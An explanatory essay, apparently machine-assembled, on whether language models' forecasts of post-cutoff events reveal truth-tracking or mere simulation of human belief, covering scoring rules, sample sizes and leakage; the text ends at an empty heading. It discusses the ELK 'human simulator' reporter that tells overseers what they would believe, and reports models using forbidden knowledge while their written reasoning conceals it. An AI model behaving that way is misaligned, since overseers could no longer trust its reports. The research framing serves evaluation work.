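# Forecasting events after a training cutoff as a test of whether language models track truth or human belief

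## Why unresolved events could separate truth from human belief

In a forecasting test, researchers ask a language model for the probability of a future event and score its answer once the outcome is known. They built these tests to measure how well models predict things like elections, prices and court rulings, but the tests may also help distinguish models that track truth from models that track human belief. A model that learned from human writing can reach a correct answer by working out what is true or by working out what people think is true, and on most questions both methods give the same answer. The two methods might give different answers to questions about the future, because nobody yet has the answer for a model to repeat.

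A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment across a huge collection of human writing, which makes it good at imitating human writers. Usually they then have people grade or compare its answers, and train it to give more of the kinds that are rated well. Neither stage aims directly at truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that imitation can reproduce human errors, and that training on ratings can produce errors the raters don't detect. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least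 truthful. This is the pattern to expect if the models had learned the misconceptions from their training text, since a better imitator also imitates mistakes better.

A language model's training text should contain nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. A forecasting question asks about something that will be settled later, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates before 1 March. The question is decided by rules fixed in advance, and that decision is called its resolution. People answer such questions on platforms like Metaculus, or trade on them in prediction markets, where the price of a contract works as a probability. A crowd forecast, such as a market price, combines many people's forecasts into one number. Superforecasters are people selected for a long record of unusually accurate forecasts.

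*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, an early test by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, compared a language-model system with crowd forecasts on questions from after the models' cutoffs. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters. Such high scores raise the question of where the forecasts come from.

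### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the clearest statement of the underlying problem, using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the plan is good. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and hide the theft from the camera by swapping in a fake or tampering with the lens. If the predictor gets the video right in such a case, its calculations must account for the tampering. The system therefore has a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

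Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from training on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer. To make the difference exact, they treat both the predictor's and the human's picture of the world as Bayes nets, which are webs of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores a value for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, infers what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

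On the training cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The labels therefore don't favour the honest one. When a labeler makes a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores better than the translator, which training penalises for being correct.

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only where the person would be fooled. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions to the problem, describes two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to answer "yes, it is there" in both because its inputs are identical, while the direct translator answers "no" when the diamond is gone.

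More careful labeling does not solve this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even training an AI on answers with no mistakes does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

Christiano and colleagues argue that it would help to have ground-truth labels for cases where a person with the same evidence could not tell what really happened. Such labels would reward the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues then show why this may still not be enough. Suppose a person operates the vault, plays tricks that an onlooker would miss, and labels the results from inside knowledge. A reporter that gives the onlooker's beliefs now fails. A more capable bad reporter, which reasons as well as possible from everything humans understand, still passes because it catches every trick a human could devise, even though it would miss tricks that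 rest on physics no human knows. "It simulates human belief" is therefore a family of hypotheses, and evidence against the crudest one does not rule out the others.

### Tomorrow's news as a label

Waiting for events to resolve provides labels of roughly the kind that Christiano and colleagues wanted. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use such labels to train a forecaster. Their predictor sees only articles published up to a given date, while a separate program, the resolver, reads later sources and determines whether the event happened. They contrast this with the common practice of having one model judge another's answers. Such a judge reviews the information the predictor already had and can pass on its own biases. The resolver uses facts that did not exist on the forecast date, so even a careful rater working on that date could not have supplied the same label.

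Testing a model on unresolved events means waiting for the outcomes, a difficulty that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. Using past events avoids the wait but brings back the old ambiguity in another form. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that once a model has seen an outcome, a correct "forecast" of it is equally consistent with skill and with memory, and no amount of such data can separate the two. The test therefore needs events after the training cutoff, although information from after the cutoff can still reach the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

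Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper on latent knowledge, considered an extreme case of this idea in a thought experiment from the same year. It involves GPT-n, a far stronger successor to GPT-3 that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. Burns concluded that if GPT-n turned out to predict future articles very well, a strong enough version would have, in an important sense, a superhuman model of the world. The inference is good as far as it goes, because the system cannot have read articles that do not exist yet, and the people whose style it imitates do not know what will be in them.

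The system might not use that model of the world to answer questions, however. Burns recognized that a network might hold superhuman knowledge that never connects to language, as with MuZero, a game-playing program that can't be asked about its games in words. Burns guessed that the language models of 2022 represented only something like what a human would say is true, while later superhuman models might also represent what the model itself takes to be true. Another problem is that newspaper articles are human accounts of events, so a system that predicts tomorrow's articles is predicting what people will later believe.

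Burns suggested telling the two representations apart with questions that are too hard for any human but that the model can answer. An estimate of what a human would say should be near 50/50, because the human would not know, while the model's own estimate should be confident. Unresolved events offer the same contrast, with the advantage that researchers can eventually check the model's confidence against the outcome.

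A modest version of the experiment now exists. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. They calculated how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", in bits per byte of text. The improbability rises for events after 1930, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. So far the model looks much more like a reader from 1930 than like Burns's GPT-n. However, some of the rise is probably due to unfamiliar vocabulary rather than unforeseen events, and the training text contained a little history from after 1930.

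The name "vintage" models for such systems comes from Owain Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models*, which proposed ending a model's training data in 2019 and having it forecast the years to 2024. Evans was especially interested in the first year of the pandemic, a novel situation in which human forecasters often made mistakes. Such periods are also the most useful for testing whether a model tracks truth or human belief, because a model that reproduced what people expected would have made the same mistakes.

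### The test in symbols

Let Y be the outcome of a question, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let E be the evidence available to the model on the day of the forecast. Let H be what people believe on that same day, expressed as a probability; in practice H is a crowd forecast. There are then two hypotheses about the number the model gives:

- The model is a truth-tracker: it reports P(Y = 1 | E), the probability of the event given its evidence, whatever people think.
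- The model is a human-belief simulator: it reports its estimate of H.

On a settled question, both quantities are close to 1 or both are close to 0, so a model would report nearly the same number whichever one it tracked. Questions about popular misconceptions can catch a model that simulates the average person, but not one that simulates well-informed people, because someone already knew the answers well enough to write the answer key. Unresolved events have no answer key yet, but H must be people's *present* belief. Once the event is over, people will know the outcome, so a model that forecast their later beliefs would give much the same numbers as one that tracks truth.

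Suppose the crowd gives an event a 70% chance and the model gives it 85%. The gap alone is little evidence that the model tracks truth, since a model that simulates human belief but misjudged the crowd would also produce one. The Alignment Research Center's contest faced a similar problem. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, reasoning that a human simulator would give the same answer in cases where the truth differs. The counterexample was a simulator that varies its answers at random. Variation in answers and disagreement with a crowd are evidence of tracking truth only if they match the facts.

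Outcomes can help show whether the model's departures from the crowd are noise or better estimates. Suppose the crowd is well calibrated, meaning that events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, and the model puts some of these events at 85%. Those events will still happen 70% of the time if the differences are noise, but 85% of the time if the model's forecasts are right. An event that happens is therefore 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, times as probable under the model's forecast as under the crowd's, and one that doesn't happen is 0.15/0.30, or half, as probable. Multiplying these ratios over many questions gives the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another.

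It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat: each event that happens adds 0.194 nats in the model's favour, and each one that does not takes away 0.693. If the model is right about the odds, the average gain per question is

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.70) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) ≈ 0.061 nats.

A likelihood ratio of 20 (ln 20, or about 3.0 nats) would move someone from even odds to about 95% confidence. Reaching it takes about 49 independent questions on average. Questions about the same election are not independent, so ten of them count as fewer than ten. Even if the model had the odds exactly right, the evidence would favour the crowd by chance in roughly one in nine runs of 49 questions. If the crowd has the right odds, the model loses 0.072 nats per question on average, and the data increasingly favour the view that its departures from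 the crowd were errors.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the two forecasts are. In a case like the one Burns described, with people at 50% and the model rightly at 95%, each question yields about 0.49 nats of evidence, so about six are enough. With people at 70% and the model rightly at 72%, reaching the same likelihood ratio takes about 3,100 questions.

When the model and the crowd give an event the same probability, the outcome can't show whether the model tracks truth or human belief, because both hypotheses assign that outcome the same probability. Adding more such questions doesn't help. If a model says 95% whenever the crowd does, and 95% of those events happen, the model is an excellent forecaster, but it may have copied the crowd's forecasts.

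The test is also lopsided because a model can lose to the crowd without being a simulator. P(Y = 1 | E) is only as good as E, so a truth-tracker with little evidence will give vague probabilities and score worse than a crowd that has followed the news.

### Three things that "beating people" can mean

People disagree, but the calculation above treats human belief as one number. "The model forecasts better than humans" can mean at least three things, some much stronger claims than others.

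The weakest evidence that a model tracks truth is that it beats individual people, because simply averaging people's forecasts can do the same. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 90%. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.53 and 0.49. The average forecast has the lower error in both cases, and this holds for any set of forecasts that are not all equal. A model that only reproduced the crowd's average would therefore outscore the crowd's average member. Beating individuals is evidence against the idea that the model copies a typical person, but it does little to rule out other explanations.

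A stronger claim is that the model beats the best combination of human forecasts, which is often not the plain average. Suppose two people start from even odds, each finds a separate and independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. The model that said 85% against a crowd at 70% could therefore have reached almost that figure from human beliefs alone, by combining them better than the crowd forecast did. Researchers could detect this from outcomes only if they also compared the model with a combination that does the same. Since nobody knows in general which combination is best, they can show only that a model beats the ones they have tried.

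A separate claim is that the model holds information no human forecast contains. We can test this by checking whether human and model forecasts together predict outcomes better than human forecasts alone. A model can pass this test even if it is less accurate than people in every direct comparison. For example, people might have strong evidence and say 90%, while the model has weaker, independent evidence and says 60%. The model is the worse forecaster on its own, but if both started from even odds, multiplying 9 to 1 by 3 to 2 gives 27 to 2, or about 93%, which is a better forecast than either made alone.

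If a combination made the best possible use of the human forecasts, nothing computed from those forecasts alone could beat it on average, so a model that did would have to be using other information. If the combination is merely good, a model might beat it just by combining the same forecasts better.

Even then, someone may know the extra information even if no human forecast contains it. For example, it could be a statistic that an agency published but no forecaster looked up. The stronger simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe reasons as well as possible from everything people understand, so it would have found that statistic too.

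## Scoring forecasts and how many questions a comparison needs

Whether a model beats people, in any of these senses, depends on how researchers score the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions they mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

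A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a one-line proof that the Brier score is proper. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

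The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% that comes true scores 0, the best possible value, and every other forecast scores lower. The table shows the average score for each of four forecasts under three scoring rules when the true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
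|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.632 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

The first two rules favour the honest 70%. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, favours 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that the expected absolute error changes in a straight line as the forecast changes, so the best forecast is always at one end of the scale. A model that learned to do well on this measure would round every forecast to 0% or 100%, hiding the probabilities it had estimated.

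ForecastBench ran into the same problem with the Brier Index it now reports, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% on this index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as proper, then corrected this in March 2026, because for a single question the index is just one minus the absolute error, written as a percentage. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

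The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on forecasts near 0% or 100%. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, and forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 10% worsens it by almost the same amount. The second mistake worsens the expected logarithmic score about 18 times as much as the first.

A proper score doesn't stop forecasters from misreporting their probabilities if they care more about winning than about their expected score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament in a university mathematics department. MacKay was leading with a few matches left and protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the player in second place had been copying throughout the tournament.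 MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score, so a player who only copied other people's beliefs nearly won.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score by knowing too little or by giving probabilities that don't match how often the events happen. Suppose 50 of 100 events will happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Bob sorts the events into two equal groups and gives those in one group an 80% chance and those in the other a 20% chance, which is how often events in each group happen. Carol sorts them the same way but says 60% and 40%.

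Ann and Bob are both well calibrated, but Ann can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability known as discrimination. Carol discriminates as well as Bob but is too cautious. The average Brier score splits into three parts that show this:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happen, and here it is 0.25. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. (Statisticians usually call it "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.) Ann scores 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25, Bob 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16, and Carol 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20.

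A model can be well calibrated just by copying a well-calibrated crowd. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated a forecaster that reported the market price plus random noise. Its calibration error was 0.006, slightly better than the market's 0.008. Its discrimination was worse, at 0.048 compared with the market's 0.058.

### Recalibrating one side

Researchers can correct Carol's kind of mistake without knowing more about the events. The usual method is Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the forecast's odds by one constant and, in its general form, adds another. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% when 85% would be right, and suspected that training on human ratings was the cause. Their system multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

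The correction improves Carol's score from 0.200 to 0.177 but worsens Bob's from 0.160 to 0.174, because Bob was not hedging. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same √3 scaling also worsened the score of a set of real model forecasts, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Crowds often hedge too, because averaging people's forecasts pulls them towards the middle. Suppose a model and a crowd both forecast exactly as Carol does. If researchers rescale only the model's forecasts, the model appears to beat the crowd by 0.023. A model that only simulates human beliefs could therefore seem more accurate than the crowd.

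FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* raised this objection to a 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting, in which the model beat the crowd only after post-processing. FutureSearch, which also builds forecasting systems, proposed checking whether the model would still win if the human forecasts were post-processed the same way. Alur and colleagues did apply their scaling to superforecasters. A fair comparison also requires choosing the constants on questions outside the test set, since constants fitted to the test outcomes will improve the score on those outcomes.

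### Scores relative to other forecasters

A Brier score of 0.15 could be excellent on close elections and poor on questions with near-certain answers. Live tournaments therefore often score forecasters against each other on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's peer score as 100 times the difference between their logarithmic score and the average logarithmic score of everyone else. If three people say 80%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on any question always add up to zero.

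A "spot" peer score uses the forecasts standing at one moment, while the ordinary version averages over the whole time the question was open. Both scores depend on how good the other forecasters are. The Metaculus crowd forecast averages 14.8 against the platform's users, but a bot (an automated forecaster, here one built on a language model) that averages 14.8 against other bots is not necessarily as good as the crowd.

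For its contests between bots and professional forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which is a peer score with only two participants. If the question resolves Yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p_bot / p_pro),

and if it resolves No, both probabilities are replaced by the probabilities of No. A bot team at 85% against professionals at 70% gets +19.4 for a Yes and −69.3 for a No. These are the same 0.194 and 0.693 nats as in the likelihood-ratio calculation, multiplied by 100. Adding up head-to-head scores therefore gives a likelihood ratio directly. In spring 2026 the bot team averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, a total of about −1.24 nats, so the outcomes were about 3.4 times as probable under the professionals' forecasts as under the bots'. That is only weak evidence that the professionals' probabilities were better.

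### Forecasters who answered different questions

Comparing forecasters' scores head-to-head requires both sides to have answered the same questions, and often they haven't. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with superforecasters who had made their forecasts in July 2024, and the two had no questions in common. Average Brier scores would be misleading here because they depend on which events each forecaster predicted, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out.

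ForecastBench handles this by estimating each question's difficulty and subtracting it from the forecaster's score. On its main leaderboard, the difficulty of a question from a prediction market or forecasting platform is the squared error of the crowd forecast on the day forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.12 on questions where the crowd scored 0.10, and another scores 0.07 on questions where the crowd scored 0.04. The second has the better raw score, but the first has the better adjusted score, 0.02 compared with 0.03.

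Other questions, such as whether a country will have more riots next month, come from databases and have no crowd forecast. For these, ForecastBench fits a two-way fixed effects regression, which treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and an error. Forecasters who answered none of the same questions can then be compared through others whose questions overlap with theirs. For example, suppose superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.04 on questions from 2026. The method then puts the new model ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01.

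That conclusion holds only if the old model was equally good in both years. But its knowledge gets staler, which makes newer models look better than they are. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, ForecastBench reduces the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoffs. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right to object, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the comparison is still an extrapolation.

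The adjustment seems much better than none. Dominus reports a simulation by ForecastBench's developers in which adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But Dominus found that when the market's error on a question rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's error rose by only about 0.067, so subtracting the full 0.10 gives too much credit to forecasters who got harder questions. Dominus estimated that this shifts the superforecasters' score by only about 0.0006.

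Scores on ForecastBench's published index are not comparable across dates, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back in before it computes the index, and that average changes. It rose between April and August 2026, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same.

### How many questions it takes

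Suppose every event in a test has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. When it doesn't happen, the first forecaster's score is worse by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

and its standard deviation from question to question is about 0.092, nine times as large. Luck therefore swamps skill on any single question, and only averaging over many can bring out the difference.

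Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real one. In units of the standard error, these requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of questions is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

If the forecasters differed by only five points, with the better one still exactly right, they would need about four times as many.

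The likelihood ratio requires fewer questions for the same pair, about 139 to reach a ratio of 20 on average. It compares only a true chance of 70% with one of 60%. The Brier test has to distinguish 70% from 65%, the chance at which the two forecasters would be equally good, and a smaller difference takes more data to detect.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting the same advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400 questions, even with a one-sided test, which needs fewer questions than a two-sided one. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350. They assume that a model typically differs from the market by 15 points. A model that differs that much and gains only 0.01 must often be wrong when it disagrees with the market, and those mistakes add noise.

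All these figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If the 70% and 60% forecasters answered separate sets, each would need about 3,300 questions, even if all the events were equally uncertain, because luck in the outcomes would no longer partly cancel out when their scores were compared. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions, therefore compares each pair only on questions that both models answered.

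The figures also assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) required forecasts on each database question for eight dates between a week and ten years away. With a correlation of 0.5 among the eight, the factor is 4.5, so a comparison needs about 2,970 forecasts instead of 660. With perfect correlation it needs 5,280, because the eight forecasts provide no more information than one. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

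The winner of a large tournament is also likely to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its skill. Among 100 equally good forecasters whose luck is independent, the top score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above their true level. Metaculus avoids this bias in its contests between bots and professionals by choosing the ten best bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the professionals on another.

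### "Statistically indistinguishable" does not mean equal

With only 100 independent questions, the test above would detect the difference between the 70% and 60% forecasters about 19% of the time. In the other 81% of cases, researchers could truthfully report that they found no statistically significant difference, even though one forecaster is better. This result is more likely with fewer questions.

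Alur and colleagues say in their introduction that their system's results are "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters, but their abstract says that its performance is equal to theirs, which doesn't follow. Metaculus is more careful about its spring 2026 result, warning that it "should not be confused with a tie". The 95% confidence interval for the bots' average score runs from −4.87 to 2.37. On the same scale, the difference between the 70% and 60% forecasters is about 2.2, so the data are compatible with a professional advantage twice that size and with a small advantage for the bots.

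To show that two forecasters are about equal, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, called the margin, and then show that the real difference is smaller. The test is meaningless if the margin is too large. FutureSearch criticised a 2024 study of 31 questions, which counted forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so someone who said 50% every time, and scored 0.25, would have counted as its equal. With a margin of 0.01 and the same question-to-question variation as above, a standard equivalence test needs about 720 independent questions to have 80% power, even if the two forecasters really are equally good.

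## How outcomes leak into the test

Researchers can collect hundreds or thousands of questions much faster if the events are already over. In a backtest, they take resolved questions, choose a past forecast date, and ask the model for the probability it would have given on that date. They can score the answers immediately, but the score measures forecasting only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. Leakage is any way that such information reaches the model or shapes the test.

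Leaked information is almost always something people wrote after they knew the outcome, such as a news report or an updated reference page. A model that repeats it is reporting recorded human knowledge, so its correct answer raises its score without showing whether it tracks truth or simulates human belief.

Even a small amount of leakage can look like skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives every event a 70% chance, and a model copies the crowd on nine questions out of ten. On the tenth it has seen the outcome and gives 99% to whatever happened. Its average gain over the crowd on those questions is

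0.7 × ln(0.99/0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.99/0.30) ≈ 0.60 nats,

or 0.060 nats per question over the whole test. That is almost exactly what a model gains by rightly saying 85% when the crowd says 70%, although this one has no judgement of its own. The leaky model's gains all come from a few very confident forecasts, but an average score hides that.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the most complete list of ways outcomes can leak into the test. They can leak through the model's training, the documents it retrieves, and the choice of questions.

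### Outcomes in the model's memory

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to help researchers design forecasting tests. The published date may cover only the first stage of training, and human ratings that developers collect later can expose the model to newer information.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no information about a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting wasn't announced until 8 November, so the answer suggests but doesn't prove that the model was trained on data from after its stated cutoff. Newspapers were already discussing a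 November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the date.

The instructions that companies add to their chatbots can also reveal outcomes. The reported instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Apart from such additions, the release date is the only strict limit on the information a model can have. Researchers can skip events from the first few months after the stated cutoff, but developers now release models so soon after their cutoffs that this may amount to using only events after the release date.

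Outsiders usually can't inspect the training text, so they have to detect memory from a model's answers. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, do this by looking for forecasts that are too good. They write the outcome as

Y = μ + ε,

where μ is the best prediction from the information available at the time and ε is the part that this information could not predict. A forecast that uses only that information cannot be correlated with ε, so a forecast that is correlated with it must have drawn on something later.

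Sarkar and Vafa gave a model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it what risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked a model to pick the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. The model was right 70–80% of the time in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, although researchers commonly treat such close races as unpredictable.

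The first result is hard to explain without leakage. Accuracy above 50% is weaker evidence of leakage, because a model can sometimes beat chance without having seen the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar and Gangadharan (2026) gave models only a date and asked them about past GDP outcomes. Even models that could not have seen the outcomes reached an AUC of up to 0.64, by using what was typical of different dates and eras. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.) A fair test for memory therefore compares a model with others that could not have seen the outcomes, on the same questions.

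### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore what it knows when asked, researchers could backtest it on any past event. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 resolved Metaculus questions, 201 of which had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read far more about famous events.

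The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked how people had done on them. Human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. Under the instruction, the difference was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a later cutoff, scored better at 0.136, although it was no better than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs.

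A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak. When Li and colleagues prompted the reasoning models to work step by step, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, but the gap was 0.097. An argument that derives a probability from past frequencies may therefore be a justification for an outcome the model had already memorized.

Sometimes the leak was visible in the model's answer. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which the instruction barred it from using. By contrast, when asked about an event after its cutoff, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, it calculated 67% from the average rate of signings, and no country signed that month.

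### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, and researchers who backtest them often rely on the search engine to exclude pages dated after the forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 Google searches with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model then rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (gives the answer).

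For 71% of the questions, at least one page had major leakage, meaning a rating of 3 or 4. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer. The figures were higher for DuckDuckGo, another search engine, at 81% and 55%. On a sample of 134 pages, the model's ratings matched human ratings 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Leaks can affect many questions even when few search results contain them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, notes that the developers of AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65% of their search results. If leaks were spread at random, a system that read 50 results per question would encounter at least one leak on 56% of questions. In practice leaks cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

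To see how much leaks help, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that gave the answer. All of them opened after the forecasting model's training cutoff. The model's Brier scores were:

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leakage | 0.108 |

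The clean pages barely helped, so nearly all the apparent skill came from leaks. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with leaked answers and removed the clean pages that would have weakened the leaks' influence.

Pages often keep an old date while their contents change. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the results included a CNN timeline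 of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. Leaks were more common for older questions, with later information on 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025.

Search engines can also leak outcomes through unchanged pages, because they rank old pages using newer information about what matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can check what the same searches would have returned at the time.

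Suppose ten old articles predicted a war and ten predicted peace. If war breaks out, more people read and link to the ten that predicted it, and the search engine ranks them higher. A model that reads the top five results and agrees with them will then seem to have predicted the war. A filter that removes pages with later information would keep all five articles because they were written before the war, even though their ranking depends on the outcome.

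### Questions chosen after the fact

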